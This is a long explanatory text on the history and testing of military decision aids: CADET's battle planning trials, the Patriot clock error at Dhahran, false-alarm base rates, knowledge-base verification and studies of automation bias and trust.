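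The timing check in the third step is simple arithmetic. In an example rule from Kott and colleagues, one unit must start to seize an objective between 30 minutes and two hours before another starts to secure it. Suppose the second unit can start between 2:00 and 3:00. The first must then start between 0:00 and 2:30. If it cannot be ready before 1:00, the possible period shrinks to 1:00 to 2:30, and CADET applies the new limits to any other task that depends on it. If a delay keeps the first unit from being ready until 2:45, no start time satisfies the rule.

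CADET left the conflict in the plan, highlighted it and carried on, where many planning programs would have gone back and tried something else. The developers had noticed that officers often knew a way round such a problem or decided to accept the risk. For example, a commander might let the second unit wait 15 minutes, an option that no rule in the knowledge base covered. Conflicts also often meant that the original sketch needed changing, and only the commander could do that.

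### How CADET imagined the enemy

The user could enter the enemy's expected actions, and CADET would plan for both sides in parallel. It also added enemy reactions itself, following a procedure Army staffs already used by hand. For each action, the staff considered how the enemy might react and how to respond.

Kott and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that moves forward through another unit's defensive positions to attack. While the two units are crowded together, they are a good target for artillery. CADET checks for enemy guns within range. If it finds any, it adds an enemy barrage to the plan, followed by a task to locate the guns and another to fire back at them. The commander then has artillery ready before the barrage begins.

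CADET stopped the chain after three moves and did not predict how the enemy would respond to the return fire. Officers had advised against going further, and in experiments, further steps added detail without making the plans more useful. Beyond that point, too much depended on things that might never happen.

CADET also did not compare the enemy's alternatives. A program that treated the battle as a game would explore many moves for each side and look for the best strategy. The developers rejected this approach partly because the commander was supposed to supply the strategy, and partly because tasks such as coordinating two units do not resemble moves on a board. They acknowledged that if CADET predicted a reaction that would expose the enemy to an easy counterattack, a clever opponent would avoid that reaction, and a large part of the plan would then be wrong.

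### Nine officers grade the plans

Some planners had told the developers that tactics were more art than science. Others expected a computer's plans to be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. To test CADET's plans, the developers took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the plans that human staffs had drawn up at the time. CADET produced a plan for each attack from the same sketch the staff had used, and a retired officer edited it, changing no more than two or three per cent of the entries.

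The developers also made a disguised copy of each plan, which gave 20 plans in all. They tidied the copies of the human plans to look computer-made, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the copies of the CADET plans. Nine Army and Marine officers, most of them colonels or lieutenant colonels on active duty, each received four plans from different battles without knowing how they were made. They graded correctness and completeness out of 10, with 5 meaning typical quality, and compared each plan with current Army practice.

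| | CADET with light editing | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade, both styles | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Average grade in the original style | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Staff time for each plan | About 0.4 person-hours | About 16 person-hours (estimate) |

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET was dramatically faster "without loss of quality". The evidence for equal quality is rather thin. Nine judges with four plans each make 36 assessments, or 18 for each side, and the grades varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is then roughly

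2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

and a 95 per cent range is about twice that. CADET's true average could have been a point and a half below the human one or a point above it. The experiment does make it unlikely that the plans were hopeless, which is what some officers had expected.

The plans' appearance may have affected their scores as much as their content did. If the human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 overall, the tidied copies must have averaged about 4.9, which is higher than the average for CADET's plans in the same style. CADET's apparent lead in the second row of the table could therefore be due to neater presentation.

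The saving in time is more convincing, although the developers call it "almost two orders of magnitude" and their own figures give a factor of 40. No one had recorded how long the original staffs took, but people who knew similar exercises estimated four or five officers for three or four hours. CADET's figure covers two minutes of computing and 20 minutes of editing, but leaves out the time to enter the commander's sketch. If that took another 20 minutes, the factor would fall to about 22, still a very large saving. In elapsed time, a commander would have had the plan in about 20 minutes instead of three or four hours.

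Some judges disliked how detailed CADET's plans were and seem to have thought that staff officers had wasted their time on the detail. Users also had trouble reading the plans, although CADET presented them in the Army's usual format, a large table with time running across the top and types of activity down the side. The developers suspected that such a table works well for recalling one's own thinking but poorly for explaining it to someone else.

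A second trial, at Fort Leavenworth, was more like real staff work. One team of eight majors and lieutenant colonels planned by hand, while another team of eight used CADET with other aids. The second team finished much sooner with plans of similar quality, and observers saw no sign that the computer had made the team's thinking more mechanical. Kott and colleagues say this dispelled the worry about predictable plans, but a trial with only one team on each side cannot do that, because differences between the two groups of officers could easily hide the software's effect.

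### Having time, and having an opponent

Staffs using planning aids had more time than crews using tactical aids because they worked before the enemy forced a decision. Aboard the Vincennes, the speed of the approaching aircraft set the deadline. A deployment took weeks and a brigade's attack might be a day away, so a staff could run a plan, find a mistake, ask the supply officer about it and run the plan again. If somebody caught a software error at this stage, the staff lost an hour of work. Planners also had better data. They knew how many aircraft they had and could telephone the port, while a ship's crew could not count on a reply from the pilot of an unidentified aircraft.

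DART's users also benefited because Iraq did not attack the ports and airfields while the coalition's forces were arriving. An attack such as mining a harbour would have upset even the best schedule. The users' main uncertainties were instead about cargo, breakdowns and capacity, which a simulation can handle fairly well.

Battle-planning software can check that units have enough fuel, that no battalion is in two places at once and that the artillery is in range, but not whether the enemy will behave as the knowledge base predicts. CADET used the same rules to produce the plan and the enemy reactions that tested it, so a gap in the rules would weaken both the plan and the test. For example, if the rules predicted that enemy guns would fire on a crowded crossing point, CADET would prepare to fire back. The plan could pass every check and still be unprepared for an enemy commander who held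 fire until the attackers were in the open.

The judges could not test this either, because they graded the plans on paper and nobody carried them out. A trial in which experienced officers played the enemy and could act freely would have shown much more about CADET's value.

CADET's speed partly solves this problem. A staff that needs several hours to work through one enemy course of action will probably examine only the most likely one. With CADET, an officer could enter a different enemy course of action and see a new plan in 20 seconds, so testing ten would take a few minutes of computing. But the officer would still have to think of all ten, and surprising ones are the hardest to anticipate.

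Recent planning tools, some built on language models, are faster still and may suggest options that no programmer wrote down as a rule. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes trials at Fort Irwin of COA-GPT, an experimental tool meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, programmers spent two weeks building AI tools, and the Air Force reported that a command staff then made decisions seven times faster. In a later experiment, described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the best tool produced courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer mistakes. The comparison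 probably favoured the software, because Air Force training does not usually cover that kind of scenario and the organisers put the officers under heavy time pressure. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told Breaking Defense (2026) that none of the six tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners by itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) reports that American regional headquarters around the world already use other AI decision aids, most prominently to choose and process targets.

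## How the software and its stored knowledge failed, and how they were tested

A decision aid could give bad advice for three reasons. Its programmers could make a mistake, so that the program did not do what they intended. The program could work as intended but have a wrong or incomplete knowledge base, as CADET would have had if enemy guns had held their fire until the attackers were in the open. Or the aid could be accurate by any ordinary standard but raise so many false alarms that officers gained little from it. Engineers can usually correct a programming mistake once someone finds it. Missing knowledge is harder to find, and false alarms may be impossible to eliminate where real attacks are rare.

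### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that another 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot missiles were launched. A Patriot battery at the nearby air base had been running for more than 100 hours, and its computer was searching for the Scud in the wrong place. Patriot ran conventional software on a computer of 1970s design, not an expert system or any other kind of AI, so the failure is evidence about software in general.

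GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the Patriot searched for Scuds. After the radar detected something like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed radar returns only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second, so it had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a fraction that never ends, like one third in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut the fraction short, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every count. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours:

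3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's own figures show the error growing steadily:

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The last column assumes a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second), which would make the final shift about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, at about 137 metres.

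The clock error alone doesn't explain the miss. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two detections. If both times are slow by the same third of a second, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained the rest in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). Programmers had modified the software several times to cope with fast missiles. One modification added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but the programmers did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it.

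Take two detections one second apart, after 100 hours:

| Conversion | First detection | Second detection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| Old for the first, new for the second | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

With only some of the routines improved, the computer behaved as if the missile had been flying for a third of a second longer than it had, so the partial improvement was worse than none. Patriot was designed to shoot at aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and to move every few hours. In that role the fault would have been nearly harmless, because after four hours the gate for an aircraft at twice the speed of sound would have been off by about nine metres.

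The Army had two weeks' warning. American commanders had left their data recorders off because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used theirs. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this from the data. They assumed that no other users ran a battery for eight hours at a stretch. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

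A rule that a person must approve every shot would not have helped, because the battery never tracked the Scud, so its crew had no shot to approve. Even a correct clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Rules that were missing, vague or out of date

Brittleness is the tendency to fail abruptly on cases the builders did not foresee. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) lists four causes. Designers may not anticipate a situation. They may knowingly use an oversimplified model of the task, to save time or money or because the technology allows nothing better. They may fail to predict how their own system will behave, or they may build it incorrectly. Patriot's half-finished modification is an example of incorrect building, while the other three causes are mostly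 failures of knowledge.

The Royal Navy's data fusion system, for example, labelled 25-knot objects as aircraft because it correctly followed a rule its builders had given it.

Somebody can correct a rule like that in a few minutes, but knowledge that specialists use without being able to state it is much harder to write down. Taylor and Reising, who edited the Cambridge workshop's proceedings, noted that crews often base their judgements on vague concepts such as "high", "low", "near" and "far". An ordinary rule needs a sharp limit, so a square on the TADMUS display could change colour between 10,050 and 9,950 feet.

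Taylor and Reising suggested fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true. A designer might decide that an aircraft is completely low at 5,000 feet, not low at all at 15,000, and partly low in between. At 10,050 feet the aircraft is low to a degree of 0.495, and at 9,950 feet to a degree of 0.505. This removes the sudden jump, but somebody still has to choose 5,000 and 15,000, and the right numbers may be different near an airport.

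Rules can also contradict each other. Here are two that sound reasonable separately:

- IF a track is in a civil air corridor AND transmits a civilian code, THEN treat it as neutral.
- IF a track does not answer the radio, THEN treat it as suspect.

An airliner whose crew is listening to another frequency satisfies both rules. Unless the designers have decided which rule takes priority, the program's answer may depend on the order in which it applies them.

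Even a sound set of rules can produce wrong conclusions if the facts change while the program is reasoning. In the late 1980s a company called UFA built four cooperating expert systems for a fighter cockpit, under contract to the US Air Force. Gerstenfeld and Hoang (1991) explained in *Expert System Management System* that an urgent message could interrupt any of them in the middle of a task, and that this might change what the system did when it resumed. Suppose the route planner has ruled out a valley because of a missile site, and a message then arrives that friendly aircraft have destroyed the site. If the planner simply carries on, it will keep avoiding the valley. Some expert systems prevent this through truth maintenance, which records the facts each conclusion depends on so that the program can withdraw the conclusion if those facts change. UFA's system could not do this. Its developers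 also found it difficult to trace the execution of several expert systems on separate computers, so an engineer might never learn why the planner had avoided the valley.

### When the computer suggests a bad route

The usual protection against brittleness is to leave the final decision to a person. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how well that works by asking 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change the route of an aircraft already in flight. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning aid. In the simplest, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, times and altitudes. In another, the pilot could also ask the computer to find a route within certain limits on turbulence and rain. The most active version suggested a route by itself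 as soon as it detected a problem.

One of the four test cases was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms lay across the route, some reaching 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. The computer's search treated the weather forecast as certain, so its default suggestion was an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might well have grown together, so a route further west was safer.

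| Version of the aid | Pilots who chose the eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in their NASA report, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. A gap at least that wide in the expected direction would appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The later paper by Smith et al. is better evidence because it adds 27 airline dispatchers. They conclude that an early suggestion from the computer affects how people assess the situation, as well as which option they choose.

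The pilots who took the bad route had not simply accepted what the computer showed them. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's suggestion. They do not seem to have considered that the storms beside the eastern route might move. One pilot said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

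Pilots who had to sketch their own routes were more likely to consider the uncertainty. In an easier case, picking the route one leg at a time made them zoom in on the part of the map where it passed close to a storm. Most of the others looked only at the national map, where the route looked fine. Layton and colleagues admitted that they had not predicted this, although they had designed the experiment to study the effects of uncertainty.

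Removing the suggestions would have made some other decisions worse. In another case, four of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes went south around a storm and met headwinds, so their flights took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Of the 20 pilots who had suggestions, 19 went north. The computer's suggestions helped when its model of the weather was good enough and did harm when it wasn't, but it presented good and bad suggestions in the same way.

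These pilots were not in combat, and nobody was trying to deceive them. But a military route planner that treats the reported positions of missile sites as certain would have the same weakness, and its user would have less time to notice it.

### An accurate aid with mostly false alarms

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a ship near a coast follows 1,000 tracks and that two of them are hostile. Its aid correctly raises an alarm for 95 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly raises one for 2 per cent of harmless tracks. The expected numbers are:

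- real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- false alarms: 998 × 0.02 ≈ 20

The crew therefore gets about 22 alarms, of which about two are real. Each alarm has roughly a 9 per cent chance of being right, even though the aid classifies about 98 per cent of all tracks correctly. This happens even when the program has no faults, because attackers are rare (a low base rate).

Raja Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock analysed the same problem for car-collision warnings in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999), and pointed out that their analysis applies to any warning system. Their example was a much better device than the one above, detecting 99.23 per cent of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. If one event in 1,000 is a real emergency, only one of its alarms in six is true, and if one event in 10,000 is, only one in 50 is true.

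They recommended choosing the alarm's threshold with this in mind. An aid of this kind in effect gives each track a score and sounds the alarm when the score is high enough. Hostile tracks tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A stricter threshold removes false alarms and also misses more attackers. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the ship's aid could produce these results:

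| Situation | Hostile tracks detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hostile tracks in 1,000, original threshold | 1.9 (95%) | 20 | 9% |
| 2 hostile tracks in 1,000, stricter threshold | 1.5 (77%) | 1.5 | 50% |
| 200 hostile tracks in 1,000, original threshold | 190 (95%) | 16 | 92% |

Parasuraman and Hancock thought that people would attend to alarms only if more than half were real. To make even half of its alarms real, the aid would have to miss almost a quarter of the attackers. Their threshold may be sensible for a car, whose driver is normally watching the road anyway, but a captain might reasonably prefer 20 false alarms to another attack like the one on the USS Stark.

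The third row shows why the same aid could seem excellent in a major war and poor on a peacetime patrol. Testers can overrate an aid for the same reason. If they fill an exercise with attackers to save time, its alarms will be right far more often than on an ordinary day at sea.

A 9 per cent chance that a track is hostile is a good reason to examine it, but far too low to justify shooting at it. Before the alarm, the chance was 0.2 per cent, so the alarm raises it more than 40 times. Crews that hear ten false alarms for every real one may also stop checking the tracks, which would cancel the benefit.

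### Checking the rules

Engineers called the testing of an expert system's reliability "verification and validation". Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* divided the tests into verification tests, which answer yes-or-no questions such as whether the knowledge base is consistent, and evaluation tests, which require a judgement, such as whether a system handles an acceptable percentage of test cases correctly.

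A program can do much of the verification. The two rules about corridors and radio calls use three yes-or-no conditions, so there are eight possible combinations:

| Condition of the track | Combinations | What the rules conclude |
|---|---|---|
| In the corridor with a civilian code, answers | 1 | Neutral |
| In the corridor with a civilian code, no answer | 1 | Both neutral and suspect |
| Outside the corridor or without the code, no answer | 3 | Suspect |
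| Outside the corridor or without the code, answers | 3 | Nothing |

The check finds one contradiction and three gaps. It can't show what the right conclusion is, so the engineers have to go back to the specialists. It also can't detect that both rules ignore altitude, or that a consistent rule, such as the one about objects at 25 knots, is false.

Each yes-or-no condition added to a knowledge base doubles the number of combinations to check. Liebhaber and Feher found 18 cues that officers used to judge an aircraft. Even if each cue were only a yes or no, there would be 262,144 combinations, and a specialist who judged one a minute, day and night, would need six months. FHWA's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems*, a draft handbook from the US highway authorities, shows how to divide a knowledge base into parts. If 18 conditions are divided into three separate groups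 of six, each group has only 64 combinations, for a total of 192. But checking each group separately will miss contradictions between rules in different groups.

### Test cases, specialists, simulators and trials

Test cases show whether the system gives the right answer in a particular situation. Developers often used only a few, sometimes the same ones they had used to build the knowledge base, so a good score proved very little.

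New cases are better evidence, but it takes a great many of them to show that an aid is reliable. If a system passes *n* independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that an aid fails less than once in 1,000 cases, its developers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. The study of Aegis cruisers that influenced TADMUS had 14 real incidents, and an aid that handled all of them perfectly might still fail in about one case in five.

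Developers could invent more cases, but only about situations somebody had already imagined. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. Nobody had used Patriot against a Scud before the Gulf War, so no record of past engagements could have revealed the fault.

Testers can compare a system with specialists without knowing the right answer, as the graders of CADET's plans and Liebhaber and Feher did. This is a good way to find advice that experienced people would consider absurd. It cannot show that the specialists are right, and it may penalise a system for detecting something they missed.

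In a simulator, testers know what every aircraft really is and can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like, but their results depend on how realistic the simulator is. In a review of mission-critical defence software, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing was often flawed. Some tests used inaccurate models, and some projects skipped testing the whole system together. Patriot shows why that omission is serious, because either method of converting the time would have worked well enough if the programmers had used it everywhere.

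A field trial adds real sensors, tired crews and faulty radios. The US Army's trials in the Mojave Desert revealed lost messages and overloaded commanders, which simulations of the digital division had not shown. But a trial is expensive, so it contains few events, and it has no real attacker. Testers may also not know what every contact really was, as in the Royal Navy's data fusion trials, where they never compared the operators' corrections with the true identities.

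Each method misses something that another might find, so it also matters when and in what order they are used. O'Keefe and O'Leary, who surveyed the methods, considered their timing in a system's development to be of prime importance. A contradiction that takes an hour to fix in the first month may affect hundreds of other rules two years later. The U.S. Army Research Institute and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Center funded four years of work on a handbook of such methods, which Leonard Adelman and Sharon Riedel published in 1997. They developed many of the methods on a real project, the Army's AirLand Battle Management demonstration.

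### What the Pentagon required

American military equipment traditionally had to pass two separate stages of testing, which the National Academies describe for aircraft and their systems. Developmental testing first checked the design against its technical specifications. Equipment that passed went on to operational testing, which assessed whether it could do its military job. If it failed there, it went back to the developmental stage, and if it passed, it was cleared for use by ordinary units. Federal law in the 1990s also barred major weapons programmes from full-rate production until they had completed their operational tests.

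This sequence suited expert systems badly. Developmental testers compare a system with its written requirements, but Gilstrap pointed out in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems* that developers often built expert systems as a series of prototypes without any. Testers then had nothing to verify the system against. Gilstrap also considered the completeness and accuracy of the knowledge base a problem that ordinary software did not have. A tester can't work out which rules are missing from a requirement such as "identify hostile aircraft".

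The Pentagon knew about the problem and paid for research on it, including Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991), which DARPA sponsored. But most of the aids built in these years were research projects, so they never had to pass the tests required before equipment was issued to troops. The developers of the Pilot's Associate and the first TADMUS aid designed the demonstrations and experiments used to test them. They were often frank about the results, but they had also chosen the scenarios, and a scenario chosen to show what an aid can do is unlikely to reveal where it fails.

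The Department of Defense (2025) now advises its test teams that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It was hardly feasible for a knowledge base with 18 yes-or-no conditions either. But when the software misidentified a ship in 1990, an engineer could at least read the rule responsible and change the number in it, unlike an engineer working with those AI components today.

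## When people trusted the aid too much or too little

Even a well-tested aid can make decisions worse if its users believe it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. The Royal Navy's data fusion trial did not establish how often operators were right to overrule their system. Psychologists studied both kinds of mistake in the 1990s, mostly in laboratories and with civilian tasks.

Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for Europe's air traffic control organisation, compared a person's trust with the reliability of the system:

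| | Reliable system | Unreliable system |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Justified trust | Over-trust |
| Low trust | Under-trust | Justified distrust |

### Where trust comes from

Bonnie Muir started from research on trust between people. We first learn whether someone's behaviour is predictable, later decide that they are dependable, and may finally have faith in them in new situations. Muir combined this with the sociologist Bernard Barber's idea that we also expect technical competence from anyone whose skills we rely on.

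Muir and Neville Moray tested this account with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, in which operators could leave a pump on automatic control or run it by hand. Their *Trust in Automation* (1996) reports that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to separate components. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less, so they were less likely to notice when it failed.

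Predictability seems to have mattered more to military aircrew than these results suggest. At the Cambridge workshop, according to Taylor and Reising, aircrew did not object to an electronic crew member as long as it did not surprise them and they stayed in charge.

In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), John Lee and Moray found that people generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and otherwise worked by hand. This is sensible if both beliefs are accurate. But suppose an officer identifies 80 per cent of aircraft correctly and an aid identifies 90 per cent. If the officer believes that he is right 85 per cent of the time and the aid 75 per cent, he will ignore the aid and make twice as many mistakes as he would by following it.

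Lee and Moray also described how trust changes over time. Their best model used the automation's latest performance and the situation one step earlier, and adding earlier steps did not improve it. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted the model for combat pilots. They added danger as a factor, allowed for faults of any size, and replaced the single earlier step with a weighted average of several. A cockpit computer could then estimate the pilot's trust and offer to take over a suitable share of the work.

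Raeth and Reising had no measurements of pilots in combat, so they based the additions on published ideas about human behaviour. For the demonstration, they treated all faults as equally serious, although a poor route, a tripped circuit breaker and a wrong database entry would probably affect a pilot's trust differently. The model is better read as a set of predictions to test than as a description of how pilots behave.

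### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Most of the terms used on this subject come from *Humans and Automation* (1997), by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who have to work with the result. An example would be a navy that removed two operators because a new aid did their work, and left a third too busy to check the aid.

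Automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's output in place of checking the evidence, is a form of misuse. It leads to two types of error:

- An error of omission is missing something because the aid missed it. The aid raises no alert about an approaching aircraft, and the officer doesn't notice it on the radar.
- An error of commission is following the aid's wrong advice. The aid labels a climbing airliner a threat, and the officer orders action against it although the altitude and other evidence contradict the label.

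The mistake aboard the Vincennes isn't evidence of automation bias, because the wrong report that the aircraft was descending came from a petty officer. It does, however, resemble an error of commission.

### Missing what the automation missed

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied omissions in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment they had to keep a marker on target, manage fuel and watch a set of gauges at the same time. The computer was supposed to detect and correct faults on the gauges, but it missed some, which the participants had to catch.

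For some participants the computer's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. People using the constant system detected about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while people using the varying one detected about 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the gauges were the only task, people detected nearly all the missed faults, and whether the computer's reliability varied made no difference.

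People seem to check a steady system less often, but only when they have something else to do. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later objected that nobody can call an operator complacent without working out how often an ideal operator would have looked. If a gauge rarely fails and the fuel needs constant attention, an operator may be right to check the gauge less often, even though this will mean missing some faults.

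Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while responding to events on their instruments. All had instruments that were always correct, and half also had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect.

| Situation | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
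| Responded to events the aid failed to report | 97% | 59% |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | Not applicable | 65% |

The students with the aid had more information than the others but did worse on these events. They had apparently begun to treat the aid as a replacement for the instruments. The comparison is weaker evidence of the aid's overall value, which also depends on how much it helped on the many occasions when it was right.

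Airline pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 of them in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of the failures that the automation did not report. The researchers also displayed a false engine fire warning that the other engine instruments contradicted. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that a warning message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. About two thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

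No pilots flew without the automation for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how many of the failures they would have missed anyway. The false memories are still worrying, because pilots who remember confirming evidence that was not there will not learn from the incident that they failed to check. The Vincennes investigators also needed data tapes to correct what the crew remembered.

### Ignoring a better aid

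The US Army, concerned about soldiers who had to tell friend from enemy, supported a series of experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues at Cameron University, near the Army's artillery school at Fort Sill. Participants looked at slides of the Fort Sill countryside and decided which ones contained a camouflaged soldier. A computer aid gave its own answer for each slide.

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students. The main result was a bias towards relying on oneself. Most students preferred their own answers even after learning that the aid had made about half as many errors. For example, a student who got 40 of 200 slides wrong would have turned down the answers of an aid that got about 20 wrong.

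Before using the aids, the students expected a computer to do better than another person, but in practice they were more likely to neglect a computer's help than a person's. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that this was because people expect automation to be almost perfect. People expect a colleague to make occasional mistakes, but a computer that misses an obvious soldier looks broken to them, and they remember its errors more easily than its many correct answers.

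Their later *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) supports this explanation. Students in its three studies at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) similarly found, in an experiment with 75 people, that trust changed more after an aid's failures than after its successes. An aid that is right nine times out of ten could still lose its users' trust if each failure cancels the effect of many successes.

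### How the same person can do both

The same person can trust an aid too little when it sounds an alarm and too much when it is silent. An alarm suggests that something is wrong, and silence suggests that nothing is. The psychologist Joachim Meyer later distinguished between complying with alarms and relying on silence. In the earlier illustration of a ship near a coast, only about 9 per cent of the aid's alarms were real. An officer could learn to dismiss those alarms and, on the same watch, stop checking the tracks that raised none.

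Self-confidence also changes with fatigue and familiarity. By Lee and Moray's rule, a rested officer facing a familiar type of aircraft may be confident enough to reject a good recommendation, and the same officer after 12 hours on duty may be unsure enough to accept a bad one. Relying on the aid when tired can still be sensible, because even an imperfect aid may do better than an exhausted person.

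Workload has less consistent effects than this suggests. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 people to choose a route for a military convoy after receiving conflicting advice from a human and a machine. They trusted the machine less as their workload rose, and trusted the human more as they perceived more risk. Yet in an earlier experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people used an aid more as its information became harder to verify, however reliable that information was. Daly (2002) described that experiment in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* and carried out another in simulated command and control. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, but a heavier task load appeared to weaken this link.

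These results are compatible if officers' reliance on an aid depends only partly on their trust in it. A busy officer may doubt an aid but follow it anyway because there is no time for an alternative. That officer would report low trust on a questionnaire, even though the computer's log would show high reliance. Daly, an Air Force captain, was particularly concerned that an enemy might tamper with the information in a command system. Warning officers about such tampering might reduce their trust without changing what they do.

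### When a check is worth the delay

Most of this research treated trust as a person's general opinion of a system. Marvin Cohen thought this was the wrong approach for a helicopter crew. *Trust in Decision Aids* (1997), which he wrote with Parasuraman, Daniel Serfaty and Robert Andes for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, instead treats trust as a judgement about one recommendation in one situation. That judgement can change when the crew learns something about the conditions, when the recommendation appears, and again after the crew has examined it.

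The crew can accept each recommendation, reject it or take time to check it. Checking makes sense when the crew's trust in the aid lies between an upper and a lower limit. Above the upper limit, a check is unlikely to find an error, and below the lower one, the crew may as well use its own plan. As delay becomes more harmful, the limits move closer together until checking is never worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the associate recommends a firing position. If the position is safe, the crew loses nothing by using it. If it is exposed to enemy fire, the crew loses 100 points. The crew also knows a position of its own that is safe but has a poor view of the target, which costs 30 points. Let *p* be the probability that the recommended position is safe and *c* the cost of the time spent checking. If a check always reveals the truth, the expected losses are:

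- accept: 100(1 − p)
- use the crew's own position: 30
- check first: 30(1 − p) + c

Checking is better than accepting if c is less than 70(1 − p), and better than rejecting if c is less than 30p. A check is therefore worthwhile only if c is less than the smaller of these two numbers. The table converts this limit into seconds, first for a quiet moment, when each second takes away half a point, and then for a dangerous one, when each second takes away two points.

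| Situation | Probability that the position is safe | Most a check is worth (points) | Quiet moment | Dangerous moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reports, familiar ground | 97% | 2.1 | 4 seconds | 1 second |
| Ordinary conditions | 85% | 10.5 | 21 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Enemy positions ten minutes old | 60% | 18 | 36 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Conditions the aid was not built for | 20% | 6 | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |

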